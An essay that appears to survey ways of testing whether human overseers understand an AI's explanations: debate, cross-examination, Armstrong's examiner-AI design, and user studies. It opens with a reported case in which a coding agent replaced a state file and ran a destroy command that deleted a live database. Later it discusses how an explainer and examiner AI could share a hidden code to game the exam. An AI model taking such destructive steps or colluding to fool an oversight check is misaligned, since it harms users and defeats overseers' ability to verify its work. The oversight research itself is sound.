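# Using a second AI system to check whether people understand an AI's explanations

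## What does checking someone's understanding involve, and who questions whom?

A comprehension check tests whether a person can answer questions about something explained to them. AI safety researchers have proposed such checks for people who must accept or reject an AI system's output, such as a plan, a mathematical proof or a piece of code. The explainer is the AI that gives the explanation, the overseer is the person who receives it and must decide, and the examiner is whoever tests the overseer's understanding. In some proposals, the examiner is a second AI. In related methods, the second AI instead argues against the explainer or questions it while the overseer watches.

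On the night of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, the founder of an online school for data engineers, was moving a website to Amazon's cloud service with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources and records what it manages in a state file. That file was still on his old computer, and without it Terraform treated the account as empty and began to create a second set of resources. Grigorev noticed, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder, including the state file, to his new computer.

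Partway through, the agent said it would instead run the command "terraform destroy", because Terraform had created the resources and removing them the same way would be cleaner and simpler. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, says he let the command run because the reasoning "looked logical". He had not noticed that the agent had unpacked the old folder and replaced the new state file with the old one, which listed the school's live course platform. The command removed the platform, its database with two and a half years of student work, and the automatic backups. Amazon found a surviving copy and restored it 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop.

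Grigorev never explicitly approved the plan. He read a reason for it and did not object, and much approval seems to work this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act, though they reject 39% of the longer plans it presents. In a study for the company, a research vendor inserted one clearly dangerous command into the session of each of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% of them refused it. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic check, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, the figures suggest that clicking "approve" is weak evidence of understanding.

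### Feeling, answering, believing and approving

Four things tend to run together when people say that an overseer "understood" a plan:

- Felt understanding is the overseer's own sense of having understood.
- Tested understanding is the overseer's measured ability to answer new questions about the matter.
- True belief means that the overseer's picture is accurate on the facts that the decision turns on.
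- Right approval means that the overseer accepts what they would still accept if they had all the relevant facts and time to think.

The definition of right approval draws on Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes a similar goal for oversight. Under that goal, a person's judgment should be as good as it would be if they understood all of the AI's reasons and could reflect without limit.

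Grigorev had the feeling of understanding. The explanation was short and familiar, and it was sound as a general remark about Terraform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) recounts how Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, distrusted the notion of understanding because a bad explanation can leave people with a strong sense of having grasped something. Henk de Regt later argued that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. An engineer could understand without the feeling if she had opened the state file and could list every resource in it. She might still feel uneasy about a cloud account that someone else had built, but she would correctly predict what the command would do.

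Several philosophers in the same entry tie understanding to what a person can do with new cases. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and say how changing one part will affect the others. Stuart Armstrong's 2017 essay *True understanding comes from passing exams* treats this ability as a minimum requirement, so a person who cannot answer anything new about a subject has a weak claim to understand it.

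In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students make a small browser game, some with an agent that edited the code directly and some with a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets. Afterwards, each student answered twelve questions that a language model had tailored to their code. The questions covered which elements the code contained, what a snippet was for, and how the page would behave if the snippet changed. Students with the agent produced games that met more of the requirements but scored much lower on the questions, so good work is not proof that the person who submitted it understands it.

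This kind of score depends heavily on which questions the examiner asks. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that Grigorev knows Terraform well enough to teach it, so he would presumably have answered correctly if an examiner had asked what "terraform destroy" does in general. But he would have answered wrongly if asked about the fact that mattered, which was which state file Terraform was reading at that moment.

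The score also depends on the answer key, which is what the examiner counts as correct. Suppose the examiner had asked Grigorev "What will this command delete?" and the key came from an explainer that was wrong about which file it had loaded. Grigorev would have said "the duplicates", matched the key, and passed with a false belief about his own database.

A person can also believe something true without being able to answer questions about it. A colleague could have phoned Grigorev that night and told him to stop because the command was about to wipe the course platform. If Grigorev had believed the colleague, he would have been right about the decisive fact, but he might have had no idea why it was true or what would have happened with the other state file in place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison Hills makes the general point that a person can accept on someone's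 word that one thing holds because of another and still have only a dim sense of how the two connect.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can understand something by luck. Jonathan Kvanvig allows that someone with an accurate and coherent picture of a subject can understand it even if the picture came from an unreliable source. Duncan Pritchard denies this in cases such as when a story meant to deceive happens to be true. The dispute matters in practice because an examiner who only marks answers cannot distinguish an overseer with good sources from one whose unreliable sources happened to be right.

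A person can be right to approve a command even if they haven't checked it properly. If the new state file had stayed in place, Grigorev would have found the same explanation just as logical and checked just as little, but the command would have removed only the duplicates, and his approval would have been right by luck.

The opposite also happened earlier in the same project. Claude had advised Grigorev to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's. He combined them anyway to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month, and later wrote that this had added complexity and risk. Nothing in his account suggests he misunderstood the advice. He seems to have weighed it badly, and he would probably have passed a comprehension check.

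How much someone needs to understand to approve work correctly varies with the stakes. A practitioner whose views appear in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said that a short-lived prototype may not require anyone to understand the code line by line, whereas a database migration requires a precise understanding of every statement. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) call approval of AI-written output without comprehension "meaningless". That seems too strong for a throwaway prototype, but it is much easier to accept for the AI laboratories they are writing about, where a flaw in the code can end up in the next model and require a full retraining to remove.

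### Why oversight relies on explanations

Grigorev could have opened the state file. For a growing share of AI output, an overseer has no such easy option, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. The standard definition, from Bowman, Hyun and colleagues' *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform humans on most of the skills a task requires. Bodkin and colleagues also cite an older definition, the problem of making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight. They argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human reviewers well before the output becomes too difficult for experts.

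On either definition, the overseer cannot redo the work, so they need some way to learn the reasons behind it, and the AI is usually the easiest source. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a contract several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. If a second AI points to a few suspect lines, a person can judge those lines quickly. According to the same paper, most approaches to the problem rely on AI systems to produce explanations or arguments, although some good decisions may rest on patterns that nobody can put into words.

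The drawback is that the overseer now depends on the explanation, and a convincing explanation can mislead whether or not it is given in bad faith. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a plausible account of an answer may not describe how the model reached it, and that reading an argument is not enough for the user to know whether to accept the claim. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a research seminar on human oversight, sets three conditions for effective oversight: errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them, and the available interventions work. A comprehension check addresses the second condition. In Grigorev's case, the error was detectable and he had the power to stop the command, but he lacked the one fact that would have made him stop it.

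### Who questions whom

Someone who wants to do better than "that looked logical" can arrange the questioning in several ways. Four of them matter most here.

| Arrangement | Who asks | Who answers | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student-teacher questioning | The explainer | The overseer | The overseer's answers match what the explainer meant to convey |
| Exam with a second AI | The second AI, as examiner | The overseer | The overseer answers a new question correctly, by the answer key |
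| Debate | A second AI, which argues for the opposing answer | The explainer, which defends its own answer | The overseer, as judge, picks the correct answer |
| Cross-examination | A second AI | Copies of the explainer, which cannot communicate with one another | Inconsistent answers come to light and the overseer, who reads them, picks the correct answer |

In student-teacher questioning, Claude would have asked Grigorev what he expected the command to delete and compared his reply with its own understanding of the situation. In an exam, a second AI would have asked him a question he had not prepared for, such as whether students could still log in to the course platform afterwards. In Armstrong's version of the exam, the second AI only rewords a technical question so that a person can follow it.

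In a debate, by contrast, a second AI would have argued that Grigorev should stop the command, ideally by pointing to the production database in the state file, and he would have weighed its case against Claude's. In a cross-examination, the second AI would have asked separate copies of Claude which state file was in use. If one copy had named the new file and another the old one, Grigorev would have seen both answers side by side.

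Published debate and cross-examination protocols question the AI and test the human only through the verdict. In work at OpenAI in 2019, described in *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had judges read a debate, including any cross-examination exchanges the debaters chose to quote, and decide which side was right. The team wanted judges to reach the correct verdict more than 90% of the time within ten minutes, but did not ask them to explain the physics problem they had ruled on. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which calls debate the leading protocol in the field, also describes the judge's role as determining the winner.

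A verdict measures right approval more directly than an exam does, since the overseer's job is to deliver a correct verdict. But it is a poor measure of tested understanding, because a judge with two options will be right half the time by guessing, and may also be right because one debater sounded more careful. An exam shows what the overseer can answer, but not what they will then decide.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to an exception. Its judges normally only chose between two statements and rated their confidence, once before the debate and once after. In one variation, the question after the debate was about a related matter that the debaters had not argued about. For example, a judge who had read a debate on American policy towards supersonic aircraft in the 1970s might have to say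 whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. This comes close to a comprehension check because the judge has to apply what they learned to a new case. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper presents this as a benefit that transfers, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result is no statistical evidence that the debate caused the rise.

The overseer can also question the AI. In consultancy, which researchers mostly use as a baseline for debate, a single AI argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge questions it before deciding. Grigorev questioned Claude earlier in the evening, when he saw a long list of new resources and asked why it was creating so many. Claude answered that Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure, and he cancelled the operation. He did not ask again before the destroy command. Zhang and colleagues study a stricter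 version, in which a person accepts a claim only after it has passed enough small checks that the person chooses. Their guarantees allow for a person who sometimes carries out a check wrongly, but whoever applies the method has to supply a limit on how often that happens, because the protocol does not measure it.

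## Can people tell when they have not understood an AI's explanation?

Someone has to build a comprehension check, and overseers have to spend time taking it. The check adds little if overseers already know when they have not understood, because then it would be enough to ask them. The case for checks therefore depends on how closely people's sense of their own understanding matches their test results, and the experimental evidence is mixed. People who read explanations tend to overrate how much they have understood, but people who program with AI help seem to have a fair idea of how well they know the resulting code.

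### Evidence that people overrate their understanding

The best-known evidence predates chatbots. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to think one understands how something works in more detail than one does. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain.

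In adults, the illusion is much weaker for knowledge of facts, procedures and stories, according to *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004). Someone who tries to name a country's capital finds out at once whether they can, but it is hard to say what a complete explanation of a zipper would contain. People may also answer an easier question than the one they were asked. In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone pairing a phone with a speaker asks "How does this work?" but wants to know how to operate it, not how radio waves work. An overseer could make the same substitution with "terraform destroy", since knowing what the command is for feels much like knowing what it will do to a particular account.

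However, a fall in people's ratings of their own understanding is an imperfect sign that they have missed something. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion of understanding. Some of the fall may therefore be a general loss of confidence after a hard task, so an overseer who feels less sure after a quiz has not necessarily discovered what they were missing.

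Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people reading explanations of an AI model. In moderated sessions with 40 people and an online study with 107 crowd workers, participants played private lenders on a fictional loan platform. They saw 16 loan requests, each with a model's prediction of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Shading showed how much each detail about the borrower had pushed the prediction up or down. It was based on Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction among the inputs. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers tested them on it.

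Each such explanation covers a single prediction, and the reader has to work out from a handful of them how the model behaves in general. The inputs also interact, so a detail that matters a lot for one borrower may hardly matter for another. A lender could understand all 16 explanations and still be wrong about a seventeenth case. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) tested this more directly by comparing people's ratings of their own understanding with their scores. In its preliminary results, people who saw Shapley explanations overrated how well they could generalise and wrongly believed they knew what to change to get a different outcome.

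Overseers today mostly read prose, and the most relevant experiments on prose explanations are in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). In these experiments, 301 people read a language model's answers to exam or trivia questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Between 50% and 63% of the answers were correct, depending on the model, so many of the explanations supported a wrong answer.

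The researchers measured discrimination, meaning the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the models had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations mostly did not convey it.

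In a second set of experiments, the team varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Readers were more confident with short explanations than with none, and most confident with long ones. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong, with a discrimination score of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none. When the researchers kept only the responses whose stated certainty matched the model's internal probability, readers' confidence became a better guide to which answers were correct.

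These results are only indirect evidence of whether people feel they understand an explanation. Steyvers and colleagues asked people whether the AI was right, and a reader can feel lost and still trust an answer. Most participants also lacked the expertise to judge the multiple-choice questions. They went along with the model 82% of the time, and when they overrode it, they were right less often than the model was. All three models are now old, and later ones may write more informative explanations. Still, the experiments show that a longer explanation can make people more willing to accept an answer without making them better at judging whether it is right.

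People can also misjudge how well they have done with an AI's help. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Koch recounts an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which 246 people worked on logic problems from a law school admission test. With a language model's help, they scored about three points above the usual baseline but overestimated their scores by about four points. Low scorers working without AI typically overestimate themselves the most, but this pattern weakened or disappeared when people used AI, so a person's skill was a weaker guide to how far to trust their self-assessment.

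### Evidence that people can tell

In two experiments from 2026, programmers rated their understanding of code and then took a test of it. In both, programmers who rated themselves higher did better.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, studied 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant was given three small Java tasks, such as a method that calculates an invoice. They wrote one solution themselves, produced another with the help of a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers told participants that the study was about code quality and efficiency so that they wouldn't study the code unusually hard. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the two solutions they had produced. After that, the researchers planted errors in all three programs, for example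 by swapping a plus for a minus, and asked participants to find them.

| Code | Planted errors found | Estimated time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

The chatbot cut programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15, and participants knew the resulting code better than a stranger's but less well than their own. Each extra point in their ratings went with a 19.6% reduction in the time needed to find an error, after allowing for coding proficiency and other factors. The evidence for this link is thin, with a p-value of 0.041, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Of the 33 participants who gave ratings, 18 rated their own code and the chatbot's the same, 12 rated their own higher, and 3 rated the chatbot's higher. So more than half did not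 report the difference that testing found in the group as a whole.

In the other experiment, Balepur and colleagues compared students who built a browser game with a coding agent to students who built one with the more limited chatbot. The students did not know they would be quizzed on their own code afterward. The agent users did worse than the chatbot users, by a margin that depended heavily on the type of question.

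| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: which named elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Recall: which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| Purpose: what is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| Change: what would happen if this snippet were different? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing between the two snippets would score 50%, so agent users barely recognised their own submissions. However, this question mostly tests memory, and an overseer with the code on screen does not need to remember it. The questions about purpose are harder to dismiss, because the quiz displayed the snippet and agent users still scored 23 points lower. Predicting the effect of a change is probably closest to what an overseer has to do, and the groups scored about the same on that. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that working with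 an agent teaches people how a site behaves even if they do not know the code.

The students' ratings matched these results fairly well. Those who agreed more strongly with the statement "I understand how my code works" scored higher on the quiz, and their ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. Their ratings of how well they could extend their code accounted for about a fifth of the variation on a follow-up programming task. But the analysis pooled both groups, and agent users gave lower ratings and got lower scores, so part of the match may come from students knowing which tool they had used. That is still self-knowledge, but it would not help someone choose between two pieces of work by the same agent.

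The students still preferred the agent even though they knew they understood less. One who rarely reviewed its changes admitted that this would be "detrimental in the long run". In Oertel and colleagues' interviews, ten participants likewise said they had checked the generated code only superficially. An overseer may approve something they know they have not understood, and a more accurate sense of their own understanding would not prevent that.

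### Why AI help lowers scores in some studies and raises them in others

Misjudging one's understanding matters more if AI help often leaves people understanding less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes two 2026 experiments that seem to disagree about whether it does. Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar Python library, some with AI help and some without. Those with help scored 17% lower on a later quiz and were not significantly faster. Contractor and Reyes tested 211 people under supervision and found that access to an assistant raised scores on a test taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later.

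The most likely explanation is that people used the AI in different ways. In Shen and Tamkin's screen recordings, developers who handed the work to the AI tended to learn less, while those who stayed engaged missed less of what they would have learned without it. In Contractor and Reyes's study, the gains were concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts. People who had it generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

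The programming studies show a similar pattern. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants found errors more slowly if more of their final code came straight from the chatbot, or if they had pasted more of the task description into their prompts. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the seven agent users who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the quiz, while the six who accepted them automatically by sending another prompt averaged 62%.

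None of this proves that careful use causes understanding, because participants chose how to use the AI. Fan points out that stronger or more motivated learners may be the ones who ask for explanations, and the students who reviewed each file already knew more about web development. A trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students, which Fan also describes, gives better causal evidence. Compared with the control group, students assigned to an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems but then 17% worse on an exam without it. Students assigned to a version that gave hints instead of solutions did even better in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam. The trial assigned the tools at random, so prior motivation cannot easily explain the difference, but it did not measure how hard each student thought.

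Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to separate the effect of how much help people get from the effect of how much they think for themselves. They gave 124 people logic puzzles about putting six objects in the right order. In the middle phase, most participants could have a simulated AI reveal the position of one object in exchange for a small penalty. The share of time people spent working alone before asking predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests did not once the analysis accounted for initial ability and independent effort. The study also suggests how people might come to overrate themselves. Those who had used the AI did worse without it than their assisted performance predicted, so anyone who judged their own ability by their assisted results would have guessed too high.

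### What would reconcile the evidence

These experiments did not all test the same kind of understanding, and only some bear directly on an AI's explanation.

| Study | What the person had to understand or judge | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Chromik and colleagues | An explanation of a model's predictions | Felt understanding before and after an examination |
| Steyvers and colleagues | An explanation of a model's answer | Confidence in the answer and whether it was correct |
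| Oertel and colleagues | Code written with or without AI | Felt understanding and success at finding errors |
| Balepur and colleagues | Code written with AI help | Felt understanding and scores on a quiz and a follow-up task |
| Shen and Tamkin | A programming library learned with or without AI | Quiz scores with and without earlier AI help |
| Contractor and Reyes | Material studied with or without AI | Unaided test scores with and without earlier AI help |

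Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to claim more understanding than they turn out to have. The two programming studies tested whether people who claimed more understanding did better than people who claimed less. People can overestimate their understanding and still be ranked correctly by their claims. For example, if every student in a class expects an exam mark 20 points too high, their predictions will still put them in the right order.

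Neither programming study could show that participants' ratings were at the right level, since no particular number of planted errors corresponds to a 4 out of 5. The ratings in Oertel and colleagues' study may have been too high. Seventeen of the 33 participants gave their chatbot-assisted code the top rating, and only six rated it below 4, yet participants on average missed a fifth of the errors planted in such code. The level matters because an overseer has to meet an absolute standard of understanding before approving a database migration. An overseer who understands the migration better than a colleague may still not have noticed which database the command will delete.

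People probably also fail to notice what an explanation leaves out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared several ways of explaining a machine-learning model and tested people both on what each explanation stated and on what it left unspecified. People's ratings of how easy an explanation was matched their grasp of the stated part. But with the explanations they found easiest, they did well on the stated part and badly on the rest. People's sense that they understand seems to be a reasonable guide to whether they followed the text, but a poor guide to whether the text contained enough information. Grigorev easily followed Claude's explanation of the destroy command, but he was wrong about the state file, which the explanation did not mention.

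Small programs are different because little is left out. The participants could read all of their code, run it and see it fail, and they knew how much of the work they had done themselves. Five of Oertel and colleagues' participants said their own programming mistakes had shown them where to look for the planted errors. Someone reading a fluent explanation gets hardly any of this feedback and has to judge their understanding mainly by how easy the text is to read.

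If this account is right, programmers should get worse at judging their own understanding as projects grow too large to read and they read an agent's summary instead of the code. Three of Oertel and colleagues' participants expected something similar. They saw little or no difference between their own and generated code in tasks this small but thought the difference would grow with size. Neither programming study tested this. A suitable experiment would have overseers read an AI's explanation of a plan, rate their understanding, and answer questions about what the explanation covered and what it omitted, before deciding whether to approve the plan. A second group would do the same after reading the plan itself. On this account, the first group's ratings would predict their answers about the covered material but only weakly predict their answers about the omissions, while the second group's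 ratings would predict both.

Until someone runs that experiment, it seems sensible to treat low and high ratings differently. Overseers who say they do not understand a plan are probably right, and asking them takes almost no effort. If they say they understand it well, they have probably followed the explanation, so an examiner will learn little by asking them to repeat it. It is more useful to ask about facts that the decision depends on but the explanation never mentioned.

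## How would an exam run by a second AI work?

An examiner can ask about facts that an explanation left out, but this only works if the explainer has not prepared the overseer for those questions. Otherwise, the explainer could teach the overseer a few answers and nothing else. In early 2017, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed exam rules to prevent this. He set out the basic design in *Humans as a truth channel*, then explained and refined it in *True understanding comes from passing exams*. Both posts are thought experiments about future AI systems, and neither reports a trial.

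Armstrong starts from the idea that a true statement from an AI may be useless to its reader. It may mislead, since an AI could correctly predict that a strategy will reduce cancer without mentioning that it will do so by killing everyone. It may also be incomprehensible, like his invented prediction that certain ratios of proteins will rise in proportion to the average electronegativity in the Earth's orbit. He therefore wanted to reward the AI for what the person ends up knowing, as measured by their answers to questions.

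### From messenger to exam candidate

In the simplest arrangement Armstrong considers, the explainer's goal is to pass some facts to a second AI, and it can do so only through a person. Armstrong rejects the facts' intact arrival as a test of the person's understanding, because people can carry a message without understanding it. The second AI would also have a reason to extract everything the person knows, by whatever means, and work out the message for itself. So Armstrong allows the second AI only to write a question, and the person only to answer yes or no.

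His questions are technical ones about a probability distribution, such as a forecast of what the world will look like if someone takes a certain action. Most people could not follow them, so the second AI's job is to translate. He also considers giving the second AI a fixed list of ordinary questions, but then the explainer would teach the answers on the list, and the second AI would only read the questions aloud.

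The full procedure has six steps. Grigorev's destroy command can serve as the example.

1. The explainer and the examiner start with the same beliefs about the subject, which Armstrong calls P. Here P might cover everything about Terraform and the cloud account except which state file Terraform is reading.
2. The designers choose a huge set of yes/no questions whose answers are close to 50-50 given P. For every question in the set, the set also contains its negation.
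3. The explainer alone receives new evidence, such as the contents of the state file, and revises its beliefs. Armstrong calls the revised beliefs P′.
4. The explainer talks to the overseer and tries to convey P′. It does not know which question the overseer will face.
5. A random draw picks one question. The examiner, which still knows only P and has never interacted with the overseer, puts the question into words that a person can follow.
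6. The overseer answers yes or no, and both AIs earn a reward if the answer is right, or at least right by the explainer's own estimate.

A technical question in this set might ask whether the number of database instances under a certain identifier will fall to zero. The examiner could rephrase it as "Will the course platform lose its database?" If the two AIs initially considered the two state files equally likely, the examiner would not know the answer, and Grigorev would have to get it from what the explainer had told him.

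### What each rule prevents

The examiner earns a reward when the overseer is right, so it must not know the answers, or it could tell them to the overseer. A long conversation between the two would be nearly as bad, because the examiner could find out what the explainer had taught, work out the answer, and pass it back. Under Armstrong's rules, the examiner has only a 50% chance of guessing the answer, so its hints wouldn't help the overseer.

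The questions need to be close to 50-50. If "no" were the right answer to 99% of them, the explainer could earn almost the full reward by telling the overseer to say no every time, without explaining anything. The examiner could also guess the answers to such lopsided questions and hint at them. With an even question, a small amount of new evidence can change which answer seems more likely, so the exam tests what the explainer has just taught rather than what everybody already knew.

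Evenly balanced questions can still turn out to have mostly the same answer once the evidence arrives. Suppose the state file turns out to list the whole course platform. The answer to thousands of questions of the form "Will this part of the platform disappear?" would then be yes, and an overseer who always said yes would do very well. Armstrong therefore includes each question's negation, such as "Will this part of the platform survive?", so that anyone who gives the same answer every time scores exactly half, whatever the evidence shows.

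To do better, the overseer has to know which answers the facts support. In this example, one sentence saying that the command will delete everything in the old file would be enough. A person who understands that sentence can answer thousands of questions they have never seen, and Armstrong hopes to reward this kind of learning.

Testing the overseer after every explanation would take too much time, so *Humans as a truth channel* suggests holding the exam about one time in a thousand. The rest of the time, the overseer can act on what they have learned. The explainer has a reason to explain well every time, as long as it cannot tell which explanations will lead to an exam. If it could tell, it might save its effort for those.

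Armstrong states that the design assumes the explainer cannot harmfully manipulate the overseer's mind. The design therefore relies on other safeguards to prevent such manipulation.

### Why the wording matters

Rewording questions matters because what someone can answer often depends on how the question is put. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) repeats an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people could quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, but few could name the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. Aaronson adds the example of a four-year-old who has never heard that addition is commutative but knows that she can't make a stack of books taller by shuffling it.

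An overseer could likewise fail a technical question about something they know. A good examiner would prevent this, but it could also make a question too easy, because even an examiner that doesn't know the answer can tell the overseer how to find it. For example, an overseer might be unable to say whether 37 is a prime factor of 1591. If the examiner told them to divide 1591 by 37 and check for a remainder, they would get the answer right but would have shown only that they can divide.

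### How far memorising would get an overseer

Armstrong accepts that an explainer could teach to the test. To guard against this, he would make the set of questions so large that nobody could memorise a useful share of it, and ask the overseer only one of them.

Suppose there are M questions, each paired with its negation, and the overseer has memorised the answers for k of the pairs. The random draw lands on a memorised pair with probability k/M, and the overseer is then certain to be right. Otherwise they guess and are right half the time. Their accuracy is therefore

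k/M + ½(1 − k/M) = ½ + k/(2M).

Someone who memorises 1,000 pairs out of a million scores 50.05%, which is practically the same as guessing. To score 90%, they would have to memorise 800,000.

Philosophers had already made a similar argument about machines. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a table. It would pass for a person, but nobody would say it understood. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that a table covering every possible 100-word conversation, drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary, would need 10<sup>400</sup> entries. As Aaronson recounts, several critics have answered that such a table could never exist, and that a program small enough to exist would need something like concepts and reasoning to converse as well as the table would.

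*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) combines the limit on storage with random questions. By Shieber's formula, a subject who can answer no more than half of all possible questions will get more than 75 of 100 random questions right at most about once in 500 attempts. He argues that if the subject also cannot store a table of all the answers, passing shows a general ability rather than a stock of prepared replies. People can memorise far less than computers, so the argument should apply even more strongly to a human overseer.

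One commenter on *True understanding comes from passing exams* objected that the explainer could compress the whole table of answers, much as a computer compresses a file, and teach the compressed version instead of teaching the answers one at a time. Armstrong replied that a person would have to run the compressed table in their mind, and that understanding helps people do that.

Information theory limits how much compression could help. Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues, in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, are mainly concerned with quantum computers, but they also prove a theorem about ordinary memory. Suppose there are m independent yes/no answers, and someone wants to be able to recover any one of them with probability p. They must store at least (1 − H(p)) × m bits, where a bit is a single yes or no and

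H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) measures how uncertain each answer remains. It is 1 when p is one half, so guessing requires no storage at all, and 0 when p is 1, so certainty requires the complete list. For a million independent answers, the formulas give these results:

| Bits memorised | Accuracy from memorising single answers | Highest accuracy that any compression allows |
|---|---|---|
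| 1,000 | 50.05% | 51.9% |
| 10,000 | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| 100,000 | 55% | 68.4% |
| 531,000 | 76.6% | 90% |

A thousand bits is about as much information as a 300-digit number. Few people would memorise a number that long for an exam, and even a perfect code would raise their score less than two percentage points above guessing.

However, this protection disappears if the answers are not independent. Suppose a plan comes down to 20 yes/no facts, such as whether each of 20 cloud resources will survive. An examiner could pick any group of those resources and ask whether an even number of them will survive. This gives more than a million possible questions, but an overseer who memorises the 20 facts can work out every answer. A long list of questions is therefore hard to memorise only if the subject is complicated, and M in the first formula should count independent facts.

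Memorising the 20 facts may not be so bad. The overseer would know exactly what the command will delete, which could be all they need to decide, even if they could not explain why it will delete those things. Memorising becomes a problem when the overseer learns the answers without knowing what they are about.

### A code in place of understanding

A reader of the Alignment Forum copy of the essay described how this might happen. The explainer could compress its advice into a short code and have the overseer memorise it as a row of objects in a memory palace, a technique for remembering a list by picturing objects at points along a familiar route. Armstrong answered that the examiner never learns anything from the overseer, so it would have to tell them how to use a code it had not seen. The reader thought the examiner could do that. For the question about protein ratios, it might ask the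 overseer whether the third object in the palace has a warm colour.

Armstrong conceded that this could work if a person were able and willing to do it. But he called the trick brittle, because both AIs would have to know the exact order of the objects, and designers might break it by making the two less certain about each other. He was mainly unsure whether memorised data would do better than something close to real understanding when the exam could draw on a billion questions.

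The theorem about memory partly answers that. If the billion answers are independent, a code of 1,000 bits can raise accuracy to 50.06% at most, so the memory palace is almost useless. If they all follow from 20 facts, the overseer can get a perfect score by remembering whether each of 20 objects is warm or cool, without learning that the third object stands for the production database. Adding questions doesn't prevent this. The exam therefore depends on preventing the two AIs from sharing a code, and Armstrong's rules give neither of them a reason to refuse one, since both earn a reward when the overseer answers correctly. Two copies of the same model might also easily settle on the same code without communicating.

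One remedy would be to have a person or an unrelated AI reword the questions in ways the explainer could not anticipate. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) includes a similar safeguard in its formal definition of understanding. If a question belongs to a subject, so do its natural rephrasings, and a person who understands the subject should be able to answer those too. An overseer who knew only the colours of some imaginary objects could not answer a question reworded to mention a database.

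Presumably such an overseer would also realise that they had not understood the plan, so the memory palace threatens the reward system more than it threatens the overseer's own judgment. A shortcut that feels like knowledge would be more dangerous. Suppose an explainer had taught Grigorev that any resource with an old creation date was safe to delete, and this rule gave the right answer to most questions in the set. He would have passed most exams and felt well informed, but still lost the course platform.

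### Choosing questions that matter

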